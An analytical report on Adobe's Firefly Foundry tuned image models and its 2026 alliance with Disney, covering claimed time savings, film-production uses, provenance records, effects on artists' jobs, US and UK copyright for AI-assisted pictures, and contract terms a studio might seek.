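The claim that Foundry turns months of work into days comes from Laughlin, who told Axios this and said that Foundry removes much of the "back and forth". On Disney's website, Laughlin said "days and weeks". By November, Creative Bloq was writing of "days or even hours", without saying who had claimed hours.

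Disney and Adobe haven't published measurements to support any of these versions. Laughlin didn't name a design, say how long it took or compare it with a similar one from before Foundry. It's also unclear whether "work" means hours worked or calendar time, much of which designers may spend waiting for comments.

On the same web page, Disney was more specific about its robots. Its BDX droids took a year to develop, and its robotic Olaf, built on the same framework, took four months. The comparison slightly overstates the newer technology's benefit, since the second team could reuse the first team's work, but readers can at least see what Disney is comparing.

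Making concept art much faster may shorten a ride's overall schedule only slightly. Suppose a ride takes five years from first idea to opening day, including six months of concept art. If Foundry cuts those six months to two weeks, and the builders are ready to start early, the ride opens about five and a half months sooner, which shortens the schedule by 9%. The designers could instead spend the time on more ideas, as Adobe says it wants them to. The ride might then be better but open on the original date.

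### What the November alliance added

The alliance that Adobe and Disney announced on 9 November 2026 gives Disney early access to Adobe's new technology, along with dedicated engineers and researchers. It also extends the work beyond the theme parks to two groups that test new technology for the rest of the company.

StudioLAB does this for Disney's film studios. Its first projects with Adobe will be custom models for post-production and visual effects. At ESPN Edge, the sports network's equivalent of StudioLAB, Disney and Adobe will look for uses of AI in highlights and documentaries and for "new ways to bring ESPN's archive to life". That could mean anything from searching old games to generating new pictures of them. Better search would be uncontroversial, but a generated camera angle on a real touchdown would need a clear label, because viewers expect sports footage to show what happened.

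Adobe says projects with both groups are under way, but it hasn't reported results from either. Imagineering's progress is also unclear, because the release says "already using" while Adobe's blog post says "experimenting." The release lists the sketch-to-image and franchise models as in use but leaves out the 3D tool. Most likely, Imagineers are trying two of the three tools on real design work and no ride depends on them yet.

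The deal is also a marketing agreement. Adobe may promote its work with Walt Disney World, Disneyland, Disney Cruise Line, StudioLAB and ESPN Edge, and will "increase its presence across Disney's media platforms". The Disney executive quoted in the release works in corporate alliances. Neither company has said how much money is involved or who pays whom.

Disney is open about what technology companies get from such arrangements. Laughlin described the hundreds of millions of people who visit its parks and ships as "an incredible audience for those companies to tap into". Disney's praise may be sincere, but Disney is now Adobe's marketing partner as well as its customer, so a studio should give that praise less weight than an ordinary customer's.

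Adobe's title also leaves room for other partners. Lang (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*, calls Adobe Disney's official "AI Innovation Partner", but the release calls it "an Official AI Innovation Partner". Disney would be wise to take on other partners, given how its deal with OpenAI ended.

### Results from other customers

The most visible result is an image model that Adobe developed with HUMAIN, the Saudi AI company. The model is tuned to Saudi culture and takes prompts in Arabic, and Adobe (2026) announced on 31 August 2026 that Foundry would power it. Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, MCIT, called it the first image model developed with Foundry and tuned to Saudi culture. According to Adobe's *Advancing Arabic-first AI innovation*, the model is now available in Firefly and Express. Adobe also plans to give more than 27 million eligible Saudi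 residents a free year of both apps.

Foundry models are normally private, so this one gives outsiders a rare chance to test Adobe's deep tuning. They could prompt it and the ordinary Firefly model for the same wedding in Jeddah and ask Saudi photographers to judge the results. That would show how well tuning teaches a model about a culture. It would be a weaker test of how well tuning teaches a character, because Tansy's scarf has only one correct look, while a wedding can look right in many ways.

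The film partners have shown much less. Promise made a short called *Kyra*, directed by MetaPuppet, for a festival at Adobe's 2025 conference. For that film, Adobe's *Behind the shorts at the Generative AI Film Festival at MAX 2025* (2025) lists Firefly, Firefly Boards, a sound-effects generator, and the video models Veo 3 from Google and Ray 3 from Luma AI, but not Foundry. B5 Studios has praised Adobe's support for artists, but neither it nor Cantina Creative has announced any results. No released film or series appears to have been publicly credited to Foundry.

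The Home Depot's head of marketing operations, Stacie Santana, spoke about Foundry in a webinar with Adobe (2026). Adobe's main public pages on the service give no figures for the retailer. Elsakr writes in a post for Adobe that generative AI cut the time to market of Adobe's own Black Friday campaign by 60%, but doesn't say that Foundry was involved.

Adobe commissioned a report from Forrester (2025) on the financial benefits of its Firefly tools. The report came out nine months before Foundry. Forrester interviewed 11 people at six organizations and used their answers to model an imaginary company that runs 300 marketing campaigns a year. The report's conclusions may help a large advertiser, but a film studio can learn almost nothing about Foundry from them.

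### How demanding each film use is

Adobe's promises for film run from early sketches to finished shots. The table puts the main uses roughly in order of difficulty.

| Use | What the model has to get right | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Storyboards | Who is where, and what the camera sees | An artist redraws the panel |
| Concept art | Mood, design and enough detail to discuss | The designer picks another version |
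| Options on set | A rough match to the real location, within minutes | The crew waits or prepares the wrong shot |
| Social clips | A recognizable character that moves properly for a few seconds | Fans notice, and the studio deletes the clip |
| Displays in parks | A character that looks right when it is three meters tall | Visitors see the error every day until someone replaces it |
| Repairs to filmed shots | Light, focus, grain and movement that match the footage | An effects artist redoes the shot |
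| New final shots | All of that, plus a performance that fits the scene | The studio pays for a reshoot or conventional effects |

Storyboards may need a tuned model the least, because a director can follow a chase even if every panel shows a generic fox instead of the studio's character. Tuning becomes worthwhile for concept art, where people are judging the design itself.

On a set, the model's speed matters more than the beauty of its pictures. If a ten-hour day of production costs $150,000, each minute costs $250. Waiting ten minutes for a picture of an alternative shot therefore costs $2,500, and the director may have been better off asking a storyboard artist to draw one.

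A final shot is harder to produce than a social clip, by more than it might seem, because every frame has to be right. A five-second shot at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. If each frame had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 120 would be right only 30% of the time. Real errors tend to run across neighboring frames, which improves the odds of a flawless shot but produces flicker that audiences notice.

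Final shots also have to be easy to adjust. Effects artists usually build a shot in layers, with the fox, her shadow and the background kept separate, so they can darken the shadow without changing the fox. An ordinary image or video generator returns a single flat picture. If a supervisor asks for the same shot with the scarf slightly lower, the model may also change the fox's expression. Colorists need to adjust shots too, but ordinary 8-bit pictures have only 256 levels each of red, green and blue, so a night sky may show visible bands when brightened.

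In the post, which is addressed mainly to brands, Elsakr promises "final-pixel" outputs that are "ready for external use". In visual effects, a final pixel goes into the finished film without further work. A picture that is final for a phone advertisement may still need work for a cinema screen, so a studio should ask Adobe what resolution, color depth and layers its models deliver before taking the phrase literally.

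The best-known use of generative AI in a finished series is a building collapse in Netflix's Argentine series *El Eternauta*. In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that AI tools had helped complete the sequence ten times faster than conventional methods would have. Foundry wasn't involved, and inaccuracies mattered less because rubble doesn't have to match an approved design.

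The StudioLAB projects start at the hard end of this range. They may involve narrower repairs like those InterPositive's tools make, which don't require a model trained on Disney's characters. Tuning a model on a franchise would matter more for a shot that shows a familiar castle from an angle nobody filmed.

### Reaching the model from other software

According to Elsakr's post, teams can use a Foundry model in Photoshop, Premiere and Firefly Boards. Boards, which Adobe (2025) introduced as a public beta, is a shared canvas where a team can collect references and compare hundreds of variations. In Photoshop, an artist can, for example, generate a mill wheel in one corner of a painting and paint over it by hand.

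Beier (2026), in *Adobe Puts a Prompt Layer Across Pro Video*, reports that editors can now generate media directly in Premiere's timeline, where they assemble a film. Adobe shows Premiere among the programs that connect to Foundry, but a studio should check that its editors can pick its own video model for this feature. Otherwise they may fill a gap with an ordinary model that was not trained on Tansy.

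Artists have a growing number of other models to choose from. The day after the Disney announcement, Adobe and Google expanded their partnership. Stout reports in *Adobe Disney AI alliance and Google partnership* that the two companies will explore a customized Google image model for Photoshop, which would add another model that artists could select by mistake.

Many visual effects artists do most of their work outside Adobe's programs, often combining their layers in Nuke, which is made by a separate company called Foundry. To use a tuned model from such software, a studio needs a programming interface, or API. A script could then request 500 background villagers overnight and file them under the right shot numbers. Adobe sells APIs for its ordinary models as Firefly Services. For Firefly Foundry, it promises only to connect models to the customer's "technology ecosystem". The product page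 doesn't specify which models have an API or what file formats they return.

It makes sense for a studio to set permissions in Foundry's dashboard by production, so that a freelancer on this year's film can't generate characters from next year's, and to remove each person's access when they leave. Any API needs the same limits, because scripts often run under a shared account, and anyone who can edit such a script can use the model without being on the list of approved artists.

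### Content Credentials and how files lose them

Studios increasingly have to tell distributors and audiences which pictures came from AI. Elsakr's post says every Foundry output has "provenance features" but doesn't name them. Adobe's usual method is Content Credentials, a signed record attached to a file. The record follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe helped found in 2021.

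When Firefly generates a picture, Adobe's software records which tool made it and that AI was involved. It adds a checksum of the picture and signs the record with a digital key, so anyone can check later whether the picture has changed. If an artist edits the picture in a program that supports these records, the program can add a new record that refers to the old one, which builds a history of the picture.

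The record is easily lost because it is attached to the file and not to the picture itself. A screenshot copies only the pixels. A program that doesn't support the standard may drop the record when it saves, and many social networks discard extra data when they compress an upload. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

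These records are especially easy to lose in film production. Effects houses usually exchange frames as OpenEXR files, and as of 2025 the main open-source tools for Content Credentials handled JPEG, PNG and MP4 but not OpenEXR. Even if the tools supported OpenEXR, an artist might combine a generated mill, a filmed river and a painted sky into one frame. Unless every program along the way keeps the history, the finished shot will have no record of which part came from AI.

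Adobe adds an invisible watermark to the picture and keeps a copy of the record online, so that software can find a missing record using the watermark or a "fingerprint" calculated from the picture itself. This works for many screenshots, though heavy cropping or editing can still defeat it. A studio should therefore also keep its own log for each shot, recording the model version, the prompt, the artist and the checksum of the original output.

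Content Credentials can also reveal confidential art, because a file's record may include thumbnails of the pictures used to make it. If an artist paints over an unreleased villain before posting an image, a thumbnail may still show the villain, so the studio should inspect the record before publishing anything made from confidential art.

A valid record can show that a picture came from Firefly and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the studio had the right to use it. A missing record doesn't prove that a person drew the picture.

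### Artists' jobs

Theme Park Insider, apparently expecting an angry reaction, began its article by asking readers to hold off on "a rage war". Lang noted that the alliance came amid Disney's continuing layoffs. Disney had recently hired Karandeep Anand, the former head of the chatbot company Character.AI, as its first chief technology officer, and had committed about $180 million to recruiting people from that company. Creative Bloq noted that some of Disney's earlier internal work with AI had been ridiculed.

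Artists had objected to a Disney production before, in 2023, when Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* opened with a title sequence made partly with AI. Many illustrators were angry that the company had not hired one of them instead. Method Studios, which made the sequence, replied that no artist had lost a job because of it.

The sketch-to-image model is a sensitive subject because turning rough sketches into finished paintings is a large part of what studios pay concept artists to do. Disney says its system "enhances, rather than replaces, human creativity". In its January post, Adobe said the industry wants AI that "elevates creators — not replaces them", but neither statement includes a commitment to keep the same number of artists.

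Adobe's better argument, which Elsakr made in June, is that Imagineers have always had more ideas than time to build them. If that is right, Disney will use faster tools to produce more designs rather than to cut designers. The company does have plenty to build. In 2023 it said it would invest about $60 billion in its parks and cruises over ten years.

But if a tool lets one artist do the work of four, the studio would need four times as many pictures to keep everyone employed. It might easily want that many rough ideas, since they take little time to review, but much of the paid work is in the detailed drawings for each ride, and the studio won't build four times as many rides.

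Evidence from the wider market supports some of the artists' fears. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by the economists Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, found that job posts for graphic design and 3D modeling on a large freelance platform fell by 17% after image generators appeared, relative to jobs that AI was less able to do. The comparison is fairly convincing evidence that AI caused the fall. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

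Concept art for a film differs from freelance logos and book covers because the artist spends months working with a director. The best-known study of Hollywood itself is weaker evidence, because it measured executives' expectations and was commissioned by groups including the Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association. In January 2024 the consulting firm CVL Economics surveyed 300 industry leaders and estimated that AI would disrupt nearly 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. Three-quarters of those surveyed said that AI had already helped eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in their divisions.

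Those three years are almost up, but job counts alone can't show whether the forecast was right. Visual effects work has also suffered from the 2023 strikes, cuts in streaming budgets and the movement of work to countries with larger subsidies. The effects group Technicolor, for example, had been struggling with debt and a shortage of work before it collapsed in early 2025. No published figures isolate Foundry's effect on jobs at Disney or anywhere else.

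Artists have little contractual power to stop the change, because the Animation Guild's main agreement lets studios require them to use AI. A studio that wants to keep its artists could promise something more specific than Disney or Adobe has, such as not laying off concept artists during a trial and publishing how their hours change.

The studio also has a practical reason to protect junior jobs. A beginner who spends two years painting finished versions of other people's sketches learns why the scarf hangs as it does and how the mill looks from behind. If the model takes over that work, the studio will still need someone in ten years who can spot mistakes, such as a sixth stripe where there should be five, and will have to find another way to train them.

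## Owning the model and protecting what it makes

A studio that works with a tuned model relies on its training material, the model's parameters (also called weights), the pictures the model makes, and the copyright in those pictures. Owning one of these doesn't mean owning the rest. Adobe promises customers the training material and the pictures, but has made no public promise about the weights. It can't promise copyright in the pictures, because that depends on the law.

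### The training material

In a post for Adobe, Elsakr promises "full ownership" of the model's outputs as well as the training data. Elsakr has also promised that Adobe will keep that data out of the base model.

Adobe (2024) similarly promised large customers of Custom Models that it doesn't use their training data for the models it offers to others. Its wider assurance about business customers' content has an exception for feedback and improvement programs. A studio should check that reporting bad pictures of Tansy the fox doesn't enroll its artists in such a program.

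"Training data" may also be too narrow a term for what the studio needs to protect. During a project, Adobe's engineers produce captions, test scores and half-trained versions of the model, while the studio's artists mark thousands of pictures as right or wrong. A competitor would find all of this useful, so the contract should cover it. Adobe's engineers will also get better at tuning models of cartoon animals, which no contract can undo.

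### The weights

Adobe calls Foundry models "private versions of Firefly models". "Private" presumably means other customers can't use the model, but it doesn't mean the studio has a copy. VentureBeat reported that Adobe would deliver the models through Firefly Services, which suggests that they run on computers Adobe controls.

No public term specifies who holds a Foundry model's weights or what happens to them when the contract ends. Adobe's English and Japanese lists of Creative Cloud product terms both omit Foundry. The closest guide is again the Custom Models terms, in which Adobe says it can't give customers a copy of a Custom Model because the model works only with Firefly and can't be separated from it.

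Adobe has an even stronger reason to refuse a Foundry customer a copy of the finished model. If deep tuning resumes the training of Firefly itself, that copy would also be a copy of most of Firefly. Adobe could send only the changes to each parameter, but the studio couldn't use them without the base model.

The studio can still negotiate what Adobe does with the weights. It will probably want Adobe to delete them when the contract ends, since the model may be able to draw characters from unreleased films. But it might also want the same model in three years for a sequel. One compromise is for Adobe to keep an encrypted copy that only the studio can unlock. Another is escrow, in which an independent company stores the model and releases it if, say, Adobe closes Foundry. Adobe may resist escrow because another company would then hold a copy of Firefly.

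### What a contract can and can't give

Adobe (2026) says in its standard terms for generative AI features that the customer owns the output "as between the parties", which means Adobe won't claim it. A rival studio isn't a party to the contract, so the clause doesn't stop it from copying the output. Adobe also warns in the terms that output "may not be protectable by intellectual property rights".

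Owning a picture is different from owning its copyright. Owning a printed copy of *Hamlet*, for example, doesn't let someone stop other people from printing the play.

The same terms also bar customers from using the outputs they own to train or improve any AI system. If those terms apply to Foundry, a studio that owned 50,000 generated pictures of Tansy wouldn't be allowed to train another company's model on them. Read literally, the ban would even stop the studio from adding its best outputs to its next Foundry training run. It might also cover captions written by Adobe's AI features.

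### The American rule on human authorship

The main official guidance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025 after the Office received more than 10,000 public comments. The Office concluded that people don't lose copyright by using AI as a tool, but that copyright doesn't protect material generated purely by AI. It judges everything in between case by case.

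The Copyright Office doesn't think a prompt alone is enough for copyright protection. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) quotes its reasoning that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". The same prompt can produce many different pictures, so the person who wrote it hasn't decided what any one of them looks like. People can still claim copyright in their own work where it is visible in the output, in the creative way they select or arrange generated material, and in creative changes they make afterward.

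The courts have settled only whether copyright law accepts an AI system as a work's sole author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming his AI system as the sole author and claiming no human contribution. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) explains that this leaves the appeals court's decision standing without a Supreme Court ruling on the question.

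Jason Allen's case is closer to how a studio works. Allen used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney, then Photoshop, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen argues that the Copyright Office is applying a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance affects their pictures. The government replies that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney turned them into a picture. It adds that Allen could have registered the Photoshop work by giving up any claim to the AI-generated parts, but declined.

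The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, asked the judge to decide in the Office's favor without a trial. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still open in July, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. Until the judge rules, a studio should assume that even 600 prompts won't give it copyright in a picture.

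#### How Britain differs

Since 1988, British law has protected some computer-generated works that have no human author. The copyright lasts for 50 years after the year of creation, and the law treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for the work as its author. For a picture from a Foundry model, that person could be the artist who wrote the prompt, the studio that paid for the model, or Adobe. In 2006 an English judge held that the author of the images on the screen in an arcade pool game was the person who had designed and programmed the game, not the player.

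A generated picture may not meet Britain's test of originality, and the government has consulted on abolishing copyright in computer-generated works. British protection probably wouldn't help against someone who copies the picture in the United States. A studio that works in Britain should have Adobe transfer any such rights to it, but shouldn't rely on them to protect a valuable character.

### Three pictures from the same model

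Suppose a studio uses its tuned model to invent a background character, to finish an artist's sketch, and to make a new picture of Tansy. Its position in the United States would be very different for each:

| Picture | What the studio can probably protect | By what right | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| New character from a prompt | The film it appears in, and any lines or backstory that people wrote for it | Copyright in the film and script; trademark if the character becomes a brand | Scripts, design notes and any drawings made before the prompt |
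| Artist's sketch finished by the model | Whatever is still visible from the sketch, plus later changes by hand | Copyright in the sketch and the changes | The dated sketch, the untouched output and the layered working file |
| New picture of Tansy | Tansy | Copyright in the earlier drawings and films | Approved designs, registrations and the chain of title |

#### A background character from a prompt

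The U.S. Copyright Office says that a film with AI-generated background art qualifies for copyright even if the art on its own doesn't. For example, if an artist types "an elderly heron selling umbrellas at a market" and puts the best result in the background of a film, nobody has copyright in the heron's design, in the Office's view.

The studio could therefore sue someone who pirates the film, but probably not a toy company that copies only the heron. A trademark would help if the studio had already sold toys under the heron's name or picture, but only against copies likely to confuse buyers. If the heron closely resembles one that the studio's artists drew years ago, and not just the studio's general style, the studio could rely on the copyright in the older drawing.

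This hardly matters for a heron that is on screen for two seconds, but minor characters sometimes become very valuable. The Minions began as a villain's helpers in *Despicable Me* and later got their own films.

The safest solution is for an artist to design the character before anyone prompts the model. At a hypothetical $600 a day, having an artist spend a day on each of 40 background characters would cost $24,000. The studio could spend much less by doing this only for characters with a name or a line of dialogue. Having an artist trace the generated heron afterward protects less, because the artist's copyright would cover only what they added or changed.

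#### An artist's sketch finished by the model

In the earlier boat-ride example, a designer sketched a rowing boat with Tansy waving from the bank, and the model turned the sketch into a painting. The shape of the boat and the composition came from the designer, so copyright should protect them as far as they are still visible. The model added the light on the water and the grain of the wood, which copyright probably doesn't protect.

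In 2023 the Office registered *Rose Enigma*, which the artist Kris Kashtanova had drawn by hand and then developed with AI, but it limited the registration to the human drawing that was still clearly visible. A designer who draws the carved prow in detail would therefore have a better claim to it than one who draws a simple boat shape and lets the model generate the prow.

A new lawsuit could strengthen the studio's position. Ankit Sahni took a photograph of a sunset and used AI software to restyle it after van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result several times, and Sahni sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates suggests that Sahni may have a stronger case than Allen because the picture started as Sahni's own work. But even if Sahni wins, the court might only tell the Office to look at the facts again.

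Artists can also add more human authorship after the model generates its output. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by Kent Keirsey, whose Invoke team later joined Foundry. Keirsey built the picture by using AI to replace one area after another. The Office refused registration at first, but granted it after seeing a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers Keirsey's selection and arrangement of the parts, not the individual parts.

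A studio can record artists' screens for important designs at little cost. These recordings and the working files will also help it fill in copyright registration forms, because applicants have to disclose any substantial AI-generated material. Hiding it is risky because a court can disregard a registration that contains deliberate errors. Adobe forbids customers to intentionally remove Content Credentials from outputs.

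#### A new picture of Tansy

If someone copies a generated picture of Tansy, the studio can sue over the character herself, because its artists drew her long before the model existed. Copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as the drawings and films it appears in, so the studio doesn't need to prove that a person made the copied picture. The studio's position is much weaker with the umbrella heron, which isn't based on earlier human work.

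Disney and Universal rely on the same principle in their lawsuit against Midjourney. They argue that the pictures Midjourney generates copy their characters, even though the studios don't own copyright in the pictures themselves. According to Mishcon de Reya's case tracker, *Generative AI*, they also say that Midjourney produces the characters even when a prompt doesn't ask for them.

Someone who copies a work also can't defend the copying by arguing that AI could have made the original. The law firm Reed Smith describes a recent case in which a court rejected that defense and ruled for Vedros, whose work the defendant had copied.

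The studio's claim depends on its rights in the character. The novelist may own part of the rights in the harbor pilot from *Gull Harbor*. Copyright in a character also expires. If Tansy first appeared in a 1991 film made by the studio's employees, American copyright in that version of her lasts until the end of 2086, and generating new pictures of her won't extend it.

Redesigns by human artists can have their own copyright. When the earliest version of Mickey Mouse entered the public domain in the United States in 2024, Disney kept its rights in the original features of newer versions. But if a model generates a new winter coat for Tansy, the coat's design may have no copyright, so an artist should draw any change that the studio expects to keep.

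The studio should register the films and approved designs that establish Tansy's look. Copyright exists without registration, but an owner generally has to register before suing in the United States, according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on the website of Thaler's legal project. Registering early can also let the owner claim fixed damages and legal fees.

### Depending on Adobe

Films take years to make, and AI models change much faster. Adobe introduced five generations of its Firefly image model between March 2023 and October 2025. Adobe can keep supporting an old model after it releases a new one, but at some point it will want to stop.

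When that happens to a Custom Model, Adobe's product terms require the customer to retrain it to keep generating pictures. A Foundry contract may include a similar requirement. A retrained model could draw Tansy slightly differently, which would be a serious problem halfway through a film.

Retraining could cost the studio more than price increases do. schneider.im's *Adobe Creative Cloud* reports that the price of one of Adobe's Creative Cloud plans for large companies rose by about 6% in July 2025. Suppose Foundry usage costs $200,000 in the first year and rises by 6% every year. Over five years, the increases would add about $127,000. If the studio also had to retrain every 18 months, at $300,000 each time including testing, it would pay $900,000 for three retrainings. These figures are invented apart from the 6%, but they suggest that a studio should consider retraining costs from the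 start, along with the usage price.

Adobe could also withdraw the service, as OpenAI did with Sora despite its agreement with Disney. Adobe's standard AI terms allow it to disable a customer's use of a feature for reasons such as security, risk management or legal compliance. Its additional terms for AI features also allow it to drop another company's model from its apps at any time. A Foundry model built on Google's technology would depend on both companies, although it isn't clear that this clause would apply to it.

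The terms also change. Adobe's *Legacy Terms* (2026) includes a version of the Firefly Services terms dated 28 January 2026, and the current version took effect on 16 March. When a studio signs a contract, it should attach the version it is agreeing to.

### Terms that reduce the risk

| Risk | Term to ask for |
|---|---|
| Adobe reuses the studio's material | A ban on reuse that covers captions, ratings and unfinished versions as well as the original files, with written proof of deletion |
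| Adobe has the only copy of the model | An encrypted archive or escrow, with a right to use the model again for a sequel |
| A new base model changes Tansy during a film | A fixed version until the studio delivers the film, and at least a year's notice before support ends |
| The studio has to pay for retraining | Free retraining if Adobe retires the base model, and the right to reject a new version that fails the old tests |
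| Prices rise | A limit on yearly increases in both usage and staff charges, including after renewal |
| Adobe closes Foundry or disables the model | Enough time to finish current productions, a refund and a short list of emergencies that allow immediate shutdown |
| The studio can't train a replacement | Permission to use its outputs and captions to train other models |
| Adobe might hold rights in an output | A written transfer of those rights to the studio, in every country |

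Disney can more easily demand all of this than a studio with one successful series can. A smaller customer should probably start with the ban on reuse and the right to finish its current film on the same version. Without those, it could lose control of an unreleased character or have to redo shots it has already approved.

The studio can protect itself in some ways without Adobe's agreement. It can keep its own copies of the cleared artwork, rights records, test prompts and artists' checklists. It should also write its own captions, or make sure it can reuse any that Adobe supplies. Once a year, an engineer could use this material to train a small LoRA on an open-weights model and give it the same tests as the Foundry model. If 60 of the LoRA's 100 pictures of Tansy pass, and 80 of the Foundry model's 100 do, the studio knows roughly what it would lose by leaving Adobe and can use that result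 when the contract comes up for renewal.
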